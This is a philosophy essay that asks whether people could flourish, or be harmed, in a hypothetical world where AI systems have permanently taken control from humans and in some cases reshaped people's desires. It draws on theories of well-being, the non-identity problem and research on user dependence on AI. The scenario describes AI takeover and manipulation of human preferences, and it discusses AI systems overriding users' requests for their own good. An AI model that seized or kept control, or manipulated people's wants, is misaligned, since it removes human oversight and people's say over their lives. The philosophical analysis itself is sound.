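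The preference model's choice seems right here, since the user wanted someone else to decide about lunch and being asked to choose again would have been tiresome. Sharma and colleagues also found that their grader sometimes distinguished between answers with the same advice only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". This makes the test weak evidence about serious losses of control, and it gives some support to the idea that people often defer for good reasons, as most of us do when we let a doctor choose an antibiotic.

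If a wish to defer is sensible, the user should still approve of it after some thought. The tired user would probably say the next day that she was glad to be told to eat. The man who had Claude write to his ex-wife might say that he should have written the letter himself. This is close to Bruckner's test of whether a person would endorse a preference on reflection. A click made during the conversation cannot show that. Sharma and colleagues suggest interviewing users and following them across several conversations.

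A wish to defer is not necessarily an adaptive preference either, since the tired user could have decided for herself and preferred not to. But some users may rely on an assistant because other help seems out of reach. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. If a man who has lost touch with his friends says he never much liked talking to people and prefers Claude, his preference may be adaptive.

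### Liking, attachment and well-being in a month-long trial

Ratings cannot distinguish enjoying an AI system from being attached to it or benefiting from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured the three separately. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an AI model that differed in how strongly their behavior encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

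The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding more of it made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and people liked the warmest version less.

People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more.

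Attachment showed the opposite pattern. People with warm versions rated their sadness when the conversations ended 6 points higher on average in weekly surveys, and their sadness grew faster over the month. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People with warm versions were also more eager to seek out AI companionship in future, by about 6 points, but they felt less understood as the month went on.

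None of this made a detectable difference to their well-being. Warm and cold versions left people with the same emotional health, give or take 0.05 standard deviations. Warm versions did better on loneliness and social connection by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A warm conversation did put people in a slightly better mood, but this benefit faded too.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of participants would have fallen into this group if their liking and sadness had each risen or fallen at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

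The trial compared kinds of AI with each other, so it does not show that people would have been just as well off with no AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, reports a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion did better than those not given one. In another study it describes, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a fellow participant, although the paired participants had briefly met in person first.

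An AI companion can be better than nothing and worse than a person. Someone with no one to talk to might reasonably choose it and rate it highly. That rating would reflect how the companion compares with their other options, but it wouldn't show whether they are content to have so few.

### Using a product and wishing it did not exist

Economists have found a way to ask people about the options themselves. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Economists usually value a product by asking how much a person would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By this measure, both platforms made students better off.

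The researchers then asked students to choose between keeping things as they were and having their own and their classmates' accounts deactivated for four weeks, as Leonardo Bursztyn explained in Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can’t* (2023). Many who would have needed payment to quit alone were willing to pay for everyone to quit together.

These answers are consistent. Suppose a student gives a 5 to using TikTok with her friends, a 1 to being the only one who has left, and a 7 to nobody being on it. She will keep using it every day but would be glad if it disappeared. She is worse off than if the platform had never existed, because its existence makes staying away worse for her.

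*I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter article on the 2024 version of the research, reports that 57% of students preferred a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram. Users would have paid an average of $24 to be rid of TikTok and $6 to be rid of Instagram. The averages have changed between drafts, and students may be wrong about what life without the platforms would be like, since they have hardly known it. The effect also appears outside social media. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports a survey by the same researchers in which 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands said they would prefer a world without any such brands.

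The students who wanted TikTok gone had not adapted their preferences. Like Behn's fox, they still wanted what they could not get, in their case a social life that did not depend on an app. But a company that looked only at how often they used TikTok would have mistaken them for satisfied customers.

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) criticise a similar inference about recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show people. Defenders of these systems often argue that they make people better off by working out what people prefer and recommending it. This argument rests on measuring welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and Khosrowi and Beck argue that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

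The students show one problem with the defence. A click on a video shows what someone prefers among the options on her screen, but not whether she wants to spend the evening choosing videos. Another problem is that the system may have helped produce the preference it satisfies, as in Carroll and colleagues' model of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. If so, a recommendation may suit someone partly because earlier recommendations changed her.

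### Approval from people who cannot leave

Anyone who dislikes Claude can close the window, ask a friend or use another assistant. This makes ratings harder to interpret, because people who dislike an assistant may stop using and rating it, which would make approval higher among those who stay than among everyone who tried it. A survey in the locked-in world would not have this problem, since nobody could leave. But Laurin and colleagues found that people have a stronger motive to accept a restriction when it is certain, and people in that world would have this motive to accept the systems. High approval there would be more representative of the population, but also more likely to result from having no alternative.

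The systems in the locked-in world could keep the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs down might get a letter rewritten, a bus rerouted or a clinic opened on Sundays, and people might rightly feel that the systems responded to them. But they would only be rating how well the systems had done something, and they might still disagree about whether the systems should be in charge.

It would be better to ask people directly, as Bursztyn and colleagues asked their students, because a woman could approve of the systems' help every day and still prefer a world where people could overrule them. The question would have to be about everyone regaining a say together, since she might refuse if she thought she alone would give up the help.

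## Whether contented people in a locked-in world would be flourishing

Suppose researchers asked everyone in the locked-in world whether they would like people to regain a collective say, and most sincerely said no. We would know what they wanted, but whether their lives were going well would depend on what makes a life go well.

Suppose two sixty-year-old neighbours, Ines and Marta, both campaigned against handing control to AI systems. After the handover, Ines grieved for some years and slowly came to enjoy her life. Marta's grief faded within months because the systems chose what she read and whom she met. Both now garden, sing in a choir, see a lot of their grandchildren and rate their lives 9 out of 10. They could be flourishing even if another life would have been better for them, just as a runner can be fit without being as fit as she might have been.

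### Pleasure and the experience machine

Hedonists judge a life only by its pleasure and pain. Their best argument is that it is hard to see how something could be bad for a person if it never changes how her life feels. By this standard Ines and Marta are both flourishing, as long as they feel as good as they say. The cause of their contentment would matter only if it affected how they felt, for instance if shaped contentment wore off sooner.

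The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and seem to be making friends or writing a great novel. You choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside you believe they are real. Many people say they would not plug in for life. Nozick thought this was because we want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, and want to be a certain kind of person, which somebody floating in a tank is not.

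Hedonists reply that people may refuse to enter the machine for other reasons, such as fear that it will break down or loyalty to those they would leave behind. They add that if you learned you had been in the machine all along, you might well hesitate to leave, which suggests that people favour whatever life they are used to. This weakens the objection, but someone who would rather stay may just dread losing everyone she knows, without thinking that simulated friends are as good as real ones.

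Even if Nozick is right about the experience machine, Ines and Marta are not necessarily badly off, because their grandchildren and gardens are real. Their situation is closer to his imaginary result machine, which would bring about in the world whatever you would have brought about yourself. Nozick was disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. An AI government does something like this in politics, but the two women still live much of their lives for themselves.

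Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, points out that the pleasures of quenching a thirst and solving an intellectual problem do not feel alike. On the view he calls Preference-Hedonism, an experience is good because the person wants it while she is having it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so on this view the torment was better for him. Ines's years of grief may also have been better for her than they looked, if she preferred to grieve with a clear head.

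A hedonist would no longer judge contented people to be flourishing if they turned out to feel little pleasure. Someone might rate her life 9 out of 10 because nothing bothers her, yet enjoy very little. Researchers could detect this by asking people to report their mood repeatedly, as Riis did with dialysis patients.

### Getting what one wants

The simplest desire theory counts every desire a person has. Parfit rejects this version because a man who pities a sick stranger may want him to recover, but if the stranger recovers and the man never hears of it, the man's own life is no better. A more plausible version, which Parfit calls the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life.

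It isn't always obvious which desires these are. Parfit imagines being an exile who will never hear from his children. If he merely wants their lives to go well, their misfortunes do not make his life worse. But if he tried to be a good parent, and their lives go badly partly because of his mistakes, then he has failed at something he wanted to achieve in his own life, even though he never finds out. Similarly, a man in the locked-in world who hopes that people will decide whether to settle other planets is not made worse off when they don't. Ines, however, spent years trying to keep people in charge and failed. Whether that failure makes her life worse depends on whether desires she has dropped still count.

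One of Marta's desires may be unfulfilled without her knowing it. On the Success Theory, deception is bad for anyone who wants not to be deceived, whether or not she discovers it. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, argue that when people want to avoid false beliefs for its own sake, a false belief is part of the harm and not just a cause of it. But the systems might have reconciled Marta to the closure by showing her a selection of true stories. They might also have removed her wish to know.

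Apart from these special cases, both women have most of what they want and so seem to be flourishing. Parfit's example of an induced addiction gives a reason to doubt that flourishing can be measured by counting satisfied desires. Someone injects you with a drug, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if it isn't fulfilled within an hour. The injections give you no pleasure, but you have an ample supply of the drug for life.

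What Parfit calls a summative theory adds up all of a person's desires, weighted by strength, counting fulfilled ones as positive and unfulfilled ones as negative. Suppose someone has injected you with an addictive drug. Each day your morning craving, with a strength of 8, is satisfied, but your wish not to be an addict, with a strength of 3, is not. Each day then adds 8 − 3 = 5, or 1,825 over a year, so the theory implies that whoever injected you did you a great favour. Parfit finds this implausible. He also shows that ignoring desires a person would rather not have doesn't solve the problem. Someone in agony would rather not have her desire for the pain to stop, but the agony is still bad for her.

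He prefers to count only global desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer not to be an addict, so on this view the addiction does not make your life better. Counting only global desires would also prevent AI systems from raising Marta's score by giving her a craving for a reassuring bulletin every morning and then supplying it. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich 2023) argues that desire theories face a more general problem with trivially satisfied desires and need some principle for adding satisfied desires together.

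But unlike the addict, who always regrets the addiction, Marta is glad to be living as she does. If the systems have shaped her desires thoroughly, they have shaped her global desires too, and a global theory still implies that she is flourishing.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. The distinction gives desire theorists another way to discount the addict's craving. It would also discount the wants of people in the locked-in world who go along with the systems out of habit or resignation, but not Marta's wants if the shaping has left her truly delighted with her life.

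Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues more radically that creating a satisfied want does a person no good at all. Other things being equal, the paper holds, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. Suppose I count the lamp posts in your street, find that there are twelve, and give you a pill that makes you want the number to be even. You now have one more satisfied want, but it is hard to believe that I have improved your life. Fehige makes this argument as a supporter of desire theories. In the preface to *Preferences*, the volume that contains the essay, Fehige and Wessels (1998) say that they take welfare to be all about preferences.

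If Fehige is right, the new wants that the systems gave Marta add nothing to her life, and neither do the wants that Ines developed for herself or that anyone has in a free society. All that matters is whether wants are frustrated, so losing her wish for a say is as good for Marta, from now on, as having it granted. Fehige's claim also implies that a long and delightful life with a single disappointment would be worse than a life without any wants, which many people will find unacceptable.

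A less extreme view protects the wants that people already have. The forum essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon them all and spend his days happily reading science. He would have more satisfaction over his lifetime and no false beliefs. John Rawls called people who would give up any attachment for a more satisfying life "bare persons". According to the essay, the pill is worse for Arneson if he prefers to keep his attachments, and his new satisfactions should not outweigh what he loses.

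This view explains what is troubling about Marta better than Fehige's does, because it gives weight to what she cared about before. However, it mainly concerns whether she should have undergone the change. Once Arneson has taken the pill, his life is full of interest and he enjoys it, and it would be strange to call it bad.

### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps people's actual desires matter less than what they would want if they knew the facts. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances. This explains why drinking from a polluted well is bad for a thirsty woman who doesn't know it is polluted. On this theory, Ines and Marta are doing well if they would still choose the same lives for themselves after learning everything relevant.

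Anita Superson, in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), objects that requirements such as full information do not exclude some women's slavish desires. Marta's case shows one way such a test can fail. To find out what an informed Marta would want, we start with Marta as she is and add facts. She learns that the systems picked her reading, that people used to vote on laws, and that many of them found voting worthwhile. But facts change what a person wants only in combination with what she already cares about. Marta has come to care most about calm, so she concludes that the systems have benefited her. The informed Marta still has the adapted preference that the test was meant to correct. If we started instead with Marta as she was before the closure, the same facts might lead to the opposite answer, but we would already have decided which Marta to trust.

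As a remedy, Superson adds a condition inspired by Kant, arguing that deformed desires are irrational for someone who appreciates her equal worth. This works well for Enoch's hungry wife, who puts her husband's meals before her own. It is less clear that it works for Marta, because nobody in the locked-in world has more say than she does, so she can think of herself as the equal of every other human being. The condition would count against her contentment only if appreciating her own worth meant thinking that her judgement should help decide how her society is run, and the contented majority would deny that.

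*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers of AI systems face the same difficulty. A system could aim to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This is sensible when people change their minds because they have learned something. But when people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, their new preferences are no better informed or more rational than the old ones, so adding information would not tell the system which preferences to serve.

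Information is more useful when people have adjusted because of a mistake. In an essay in Fehige and Wessels's collection, Richard Brandt lists several faults in how preferences form, such as generalising from abnormal cases and taking over the suggestions of teachers. He regards a preference as rationally criticised if thinking about these faults changes it. A man who decided after one disastrous parliament that humans cannot govern might change his mind if he learned about better ones. Ines made no such mistake, so her preference would probably stay the same. If it changed, an informed-desire theorist would have to conclude that she was doing less well than she thought.

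### Happiness that is informed and one's own

L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) argues that a person is well off if she is happy and her happiness is authentic, which requires it to be both informed and autonomous. Sumner uses "happiness" to mean satisfaction with one's life, which involves feeling good about it and judging that it meets one's own standards.

Under the information condition, a fact matters only if learning it would change how satisfied she is, given her own priorities. Suppose a woman has been happy for years with a partner who was secretly unfaithful. When she finds out, she might decide that those years were a sham or that they were good anyway, and Sumner would leave that to her. Ines already knows that people have lost control for good. But suppose she learned that the systems could safely hand it back tomorrow and never will. If this would ruin her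 satisfaction with her life, her present happiness is not authentic.

The autonomy condition requires that the standards by which a person judges her life not come from manipulation, indoctrination, or an upbringing that left her unable to question them. Ines meets this condition because nobody engineered her change of heart and she can still question it, but Marta does not. Marta's case also shows why Sumner needs both conditions. Systems that stop her caring about a fact also make it irrelevant to her satisfaction, so she could pass the information condition just by being indifferent to what she doesn't know.

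Marta may still be happy, but because she fails to meet the condition, we can no longer take her word for how well her life is going, and Sumner has no list of goods to consult instead. She could still make her happiness authentic by examining her standards independently and deciding to keep them.

People born after the lock-in would have learned their standards from others, as everyone does. If their schools taught them to compare forms of government and argue about them, they could meet Sumner's condition that happiness be authentic, even though they had no power to change their own government. If their schools taught them only to be grateful, the authenticity of their happiness would be in doubt.

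### Friendship, knowledge and achievement without political control

Objective list theorists do not need to rely on what Ines and Marta think of their lives. Parfit retells Rawls's story of a man who could make great progress in mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man's life seems to lack something even if it is the life he wants. Parfit suggests that a list of goods might include knowledge, moral goodness, raising children well, appreciating real beauty, and using one's reason and talents. He names manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity as possible bad things.

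Friendship could survive almost untouched, because friends need each other's time and attention, not political control. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* similarly argues that care, parenting and contemplation can remain deeply valuable even when nobody pays for them and machines can imitate what they produce. The danger to friendship lies in private life, because people who let AI systems write their letters and settle their quarrels, as some Claude users did, may hardly know their friends.

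Much knowledge would survive too. Very few people who know that DNA is a double helix helped discover it, and Marta can learn genetics or ancient Greek as well as anyone today. But she may not understand her own society or how she came to accept it.

Achievement is harder to assess because some achievements matter for their difficulty and others for their results. Running a marathon is an achievement even though a car covers the distance faster, and people still play chess decades after a computer beat the world champion. But a scientist who ends a disease, or a campaigner who gets an unjust law repealed, has also helped other people. If AI systems make every important decision and do the important research, people will largely lose the chance to achieve things of that kind.

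Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would have left to do if machines could do everything better. He thinks people would lose far more than jobs. Exercise might seem pointless if a pill kept people fit, and parents might wonder why they should raise a child whom a machine could raise better. Yet he argues that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could take on artificial purposes, as a golfer does when she decides to get a ball into a hole using only a club. Other purposes would come from traditions and relationships, such as writing a song for a friend who wants one written by you, even if a machine could write a better one.

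None of these things requires control over where society is going. Bostrom's book gives good reason to think that a life without important decisions need not be empty. But he is imagining a world in which people's practical problems have been solved well, so the book is not a defence of misaligned AI, and it does not show that political control is worthless.

On most objective lists, then, Ines has a good life with some real gaps. Nussbaum would call her lack of political control an injustice, but that is compatible with living well. Marta has the same goods, but her life also contains at least one bad thing that Parfit mentions, since the systems have manipulated her. List theorists do not agree on how to weigh that against a happy family and a good choir. They would judge both lives much more harshly if the women had handed over their private decisions as well.

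Perfectionists think that people flourish by developing and exercising characteristic human capacities. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) gives self-mastery, courage, compassion and practical wisdom as examples. Aristotle thought that human beings are political by nature, so a follower of his could argue that people who never deliberate about their common affairs leave an important capacity unused, however well they run their households.

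This is a good reason to deny that Ines is flourishing completely. But perfectionists should separate the effects of lock-in from those of comfort. People in the locked-in world have few occasions for courage because they are safe, and the same would be true in an equally safe democracy. Ines can still use practical wisdom to help a troubled grandson or keep the peace in her choir. If the systems also left schools and housing to local assemblies, she could use it in public life too, and a perfectionist's verdict might become favourable.

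The table assumes that people's reports are sincere and that their daily lives are as comfortable as the test case stipulates.

| Theory | Adjusted unaided, like Ines | Shaped by the systems, like Marta | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Flourishing | Flourishing | Their moods are flat or unhappy |
| Actual desires about one's own life | Flourishing | Flourishing | A strong desire, such as not to be deceived, is unfulfilled |
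| Fehige's view | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong | They still have frustrated wants, or dropped ones count |
| Informed desires | Probably flourishing | Passes, but the test is unreliable | They would choose another life if they knew the facts |
| Authentic happiness | Flourishing | In doubt | For Ines, a fact that would spoil her satisfaction; for Marta, independent reflection |
| Objective list | Mostly flourishing | Mixed, because of the manipulation | For Ines, handing over private life as well; for Marta, giving manipulation little weight |
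| Perfectionism | Partly flourishing | Partly flourishing, less so if she cannot think critically | Real decisions for local assemblies, or the decay of private judgement |

None of these theories implies that Ines's life is bad overall. To conclude that it is, a critic would have to give her lack of political control more weight than almost everything good in her life. The case that Marta is not flourishing is stronger, but it depends on the systems having manipulated her, which they could have done without closing off anyone's future.

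### Proposals for AI that serves more than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should not target preferences. They want each system instead to meet standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what a person values, leaves hard choices to her and lets her values change without manipulating them. The systems that shaped Marta fail badly by this standard. But the standard applies to the assistant's conduct, and bad conduct can produce a good result. Breakey's tennis player Amy, for instance, has a sport she loves because her parents treated her badly.

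*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* connects conduct and result more closely. It distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from the flourishing that comes with a commitment a person has thought about, endorses and can revise. It treats agency as part of what is valuable, and agency includes taking part in governing the systems that structure one's choices. Ines and Marta both have no part in governing those systems, and comfort does not automatically compensate for violations of fundamental flourishing. If we accepted the paper's definition, this would settle the test case. But someone who thinks Ines is flourishing will ask why agency over her own life isn't enough, and the definition alone is not a reason.

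Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm. They decline to choose between theories of well-being and expect the elements of each to reinforce one another. For instance, developing virtues can help people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. They also insist that users and communities decide what a system should pursue. A person may authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals, but the system should not define those goals for her. By this standard, Marta's flourishing is not her own work, even if her health, friendships and mood are excellent.

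Laukkonen and colleagues also raise a difficulty for their own programme. People often misjudge what will make them better off, so a system designed to look after someone's long-term good may have reason to resist her requests. They leave open when that would be acceptable and who has the standing to decide. Whoever programmed the systems that calmed Marta might have had the same justification.

### The charge of mistaking an unfamiliar good life for a bad one

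A defender of the locked-in world could say that critics judge it by the customs of modern democracies. Most people who have ever lived had no say in where their societies were going. If flourishing requires a say, then almost no medieval farmer flourished, however much he loved his family and his work. Other human beings did make the decisions in his day, and his descendants might one day have made them, but it is hard to see how either fact made his own life go better.

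Defenders can also appeal to long traditions of thought about the good life. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Buddhists have understood flourishing as liberation from craving, while Confucians stress harmony and moral self-cultivation within hierarchical relationships. Someone from either tradition might be puzzled by the idea that a good life requires control over civilisation. But neither tradition simply endorses comfort, and a Buddhist might think Marta has exchanged one attachment for several others and is no nearer to liberation.

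The charge is strongest when critics have never looked closely at the lives they condemn. Barnes made a similar complaint about people who assume that disabled people must be unhappy. Critics who imagine the locked-in world tend to focus on the parliament that decides nothing. Ines thinks about it perhaps once a month, and spends the rest of her time on things the critics would also consider worthwhile. So I think that, on the most plausible theories, many people like her would be flourishing, though some of them would be missing something that matters.

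Marta's defenders cannot rely on her testimony in the same way. A person's contentment is evidence that her life is good only if she would be less likely to feel it when her life was bad. Ines would complain if the clinics closed or her grandchildren stopped visiting, so her contentment is informative. Marta might be equally content if the systems had put her in a cell. To find out how her life is going, we would have to look at the life itself, and much of it, such as the grandchildren, the choir and the garden, would be good.

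## Whether they would be harmed, including people born into that world

A pianist who loses two fingers in an accident may become an excellent teacher and have a good life, but the accident still harmed her. Likewise, Ines could be living well in the locked-in world even though the closure deprived her of a much better life.

Philosophers most often explain harm by a comparison of this kind. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and the difference measures the harm:

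harm = (her well-being if the event had not happened) − (her well-being as things are).

A negative result means Ines benefited. We need a theory of well-being to assign the numbers, so people who disagree about what makes her life good may also disagree about whether she has lost anything.

### What the closure cost people who lived through it

Suppose Ines lives for forty years after the closure at a level of 7 out of 10, for a total of 280. The table compares this with four other lives. All the numbers are invented.

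| Baseline | Her life on that baseline | Total | Her locked-in life is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her life before the closure, continued at the same level | 40 years at 6 | 240 | better by 40 |
| An open future in which people use AI well | 40 years at 8 | 320 | worse by 40 |
| An open future in which people use AI badly | 40 years at 5 | 200 | better by 80 |
| Extinction two years later | 2 years at 6 | 12 | better by 268 |

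Ines is better off than she was before the closure, but comparing her present with her past leaves out anything she would otherwise have gained. A man who cheats a student out of an inheritance harms her, even though she is no poorer than she was the day before.

The counterfactual account therefore compares her life with whatever would have happened without the closure. We can't choose the row that gives the answer we want. If people would have used AI well, the closure harmed Ines, but if they were about to destroy themselves, it gave her nearly forty years of life. Perhaps nobody in the locked-in world knows which is true. At the time of the closure, people could at most have estimated the chances. With a 50% chance of good use, 30% of bad use and 20% of extinction, an open future was worth 222 to Ines on average, so the closure was a good bet for her. With chances of 80%, 15% and 5%,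 an open future was worth 287, and the closure was a slightly bad bet.

The extinction baseline is the easiest to misuse. Suppose the AI systems stopped a war that would have killed everyone and then kept control. Stopping the war benefited Ines enormously, but if the systems could have handed power back a year later, keeping it may have harmed her. Similarly, a captain who rescues a drowning man and then keeps him aboard as an unpaid servant cannot excuse this by saying that the man would otherwise have died.

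The account also has trouble with back-up causes. Suppose one company releases the system that closes the world, and a rival would have released a similar one a week later. Ines would have been no better off if the first company had held back, so the formula implies that its release did her almost no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports Bontly's proposal to ask instead whether a choice affects a person for the worse, meaning that it has some adverse effect on her. The first company would then be responsible. But the proposal would also count against a rescuer who breaks someone's arm while dragging him out of a fire, so we would still need to weigh the adverse effects against the good ones.

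If we consider the shaping of Marta's wants separately from the closure, it benefited her unless manipulation is bad for a person in itself. Once the world had closed, she would probably have grieved for years, as Ines did, and the systems spared her most of that. Anyone who thinks she has a complaint about the shaping must either count manipulation as a harm or accept that people can be wronged without being harmed.

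### People who would not otherwise exist

Ines's granddaughter Clara was born twenty years after the closure. Each of us developed from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, or perhaps even a second later, they would almost certainly have had somebody else. The closure changed what work people did, where they lived and when they had children. Without it, Clara's parents might never have met, and even if they had, they would probably have had different children. Ines might have had a happier grandchild instead of Clara. As long as Clara's life is worth living, she can't say she would have been better off without the closure.

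People born into that world raise the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. In one of his examples, a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the decision also affects who has children with whom and when, so the people living then would never have existed if the community had conserved. Parfit describes the intuition behind the problem as "what is bad must be bad for someone". If that is right, the community seems to have done nothing wrong, which few people can believe. In Gregory Kavka's harsher case, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is hard but worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none.

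Some philosophers accept the surprising conclusion. David Boonin argues that we find it hard to believe because people who are badly off have usually been made worse off, and we forget that these cases are exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have clearly understood this distinction since Parfit and still think the community acts wrongly. Boonin's view would not excuse the closure anyway, because Ines and billions of others were already alive when it happened.

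The non-identity problem is also less of an obstacle here than in Parfit's example, because the closure continues after Clara is born. If returning control to people tomorrow would improve Clara's life, the systems are making her worse off by keeping it, which the ordinary comparative account counts as a harm. The developers could be responsible for it too. Suppose they could have programmed the systems to hand back power after fifty years, without changing anything before then. Clara would still have been born, and would have had a say from the age of thirty. If having a say would have made her life better, the developers harmed her by leaving this provision out.

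Another reply, from some philosophers, is that a choice like the closure did not make Clara's existence more probable, because beforehand she was extraordinarily unlikely to be born whether or not the world closed. If her chance of existing was one in a trillion either way, and her life would be worth 8 in an open world and 7 in a closed one, the open world offered her better prospects. This seems right about her prospects before the closure, but the person now complaining does owe her existence to it.

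Both replies assume that Clara would live better in an open society. If the correct theory of well-being implies that having a say would not benefit her, she is not comparatively harmed, and any objection on her behalf needs another basis.

### Bad states and worse worlds

Elizabeth Harman thinks that an action harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease, disability or death, even if it doesn't make her worse off. Seana Shiffrin supports a similar view with an example in which someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. You are richer overall, but the blow still harmed you. These accounts deal well with Kavka's case, because slavery is bad for the child even if he would otherwise not have existed.

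They are less useful for Clara, who is healthy, safe and content. None of Harman's examples of a bad state describes her life as a whole. Her life also passes Bonnie Steinbock's test, because it holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. We could add having no political control to the list of bad states, but the dispute is about whether that is bad for someone who doesn't mind. Barnes's complaint about treating disability as a misfortune gives us reason to be wary of settling that dispute with a list.

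Non-comparative harm is also very common. People in an open society fall ill and die too, perhaps earlier than people in the locked-in world. If bringing someone into a life that contains bad states harms her, the open society may cause more of this harm.

On impersonal theories, one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person. Suppose the locked-in world contains ten billion people at welfare level 7, and the open future would have contained ten billion different people at level 8. The locked-in world is then worse by ten billion points.

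The comparison becomes harder when the populations differ in size. If the systems support twenty billion people at 5, their total is 100 billion, compared with 80 billion for the open future. The locked-in world is therefore better according to a theory that adds up everyone's well-being. Such a theory also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous number of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number who live very well. The open future is better according to a theory that takes the average, by 8 to 5. But that theory implies that parents should not have a very happy child if everyone else is happier still.

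Impersonal theories do not show that Clara herself has a complaint, because the loss they count would be just as great if it consisted only in happy people never being born.

### Contented and unfree

Someone can also wrong a person without lowering her well-being. In James Woodward's example, a ticket agent refuses to sell a man named Smith a seat because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still violated his rights. David Velleman thinks that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that she does not give up this right by being glad to be alive. If people have a right to a say in how their society is run, denying Clara that say can wrong her, however well she lives.

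Parfit doubted that violating a right matters much if the person doesn't regret it. We assume that an unconscious patient would agree to an urgent heart operation, so we don't think the surgeon wrongs him by cutting open his chest. Perhaps we should likewise assume that Clara would agree to the closure, since she owes her life to it and likes the result. But the surgeon has to open the patient's chest to save him, whereas Clara is already alive and could now be given a say without risk to her existence. And if she has never seriously considered having a say, we can't treat her contentment as a decision to give it up.

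Another objection is that this right would make too many acts wrong. If being born without a say wrongs a child, then Clara's parents wronged her by having her. The same problem arises for an enslaved couple who have a child, knowing that it will be a slave. It seems clear that the couple do no wrong and that the slaveholders do. One possible explanation is that the slaveholders exploit the child and the parents don't. Similarly, Clara's complaint would be against whoever took away people's control or could restore it, not against her parents, who never had that control and so couldn't give it to her.

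In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He later realised that, on this definition, a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave his cell, and a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want the life he had arranged for them. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on which options are open to a person, including options she doesn't want. Learning to want only what she can get may make her happier or safer, but it does not make her freer.

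By this standard, Ines and Marta are equally unfree to change their society's direction, although they became content in very different ways. Epictetus taught an inner freedom that even a prisoner can have.

The philosopher Philip Pettit carried Berlin's argument further. If a master lets his servant do as she likes while he is in a good mood, she can keep every option open by flattering him. Pettit thinks it would be as absurd to say that flattery makes her free as to say that the prisoner becomes free by changing his wants. The master could still close any option whenever he chose. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere on an arbitrary basis in certain choices that another person is in a position to make, so the master dominates the servant even if he never interferes.

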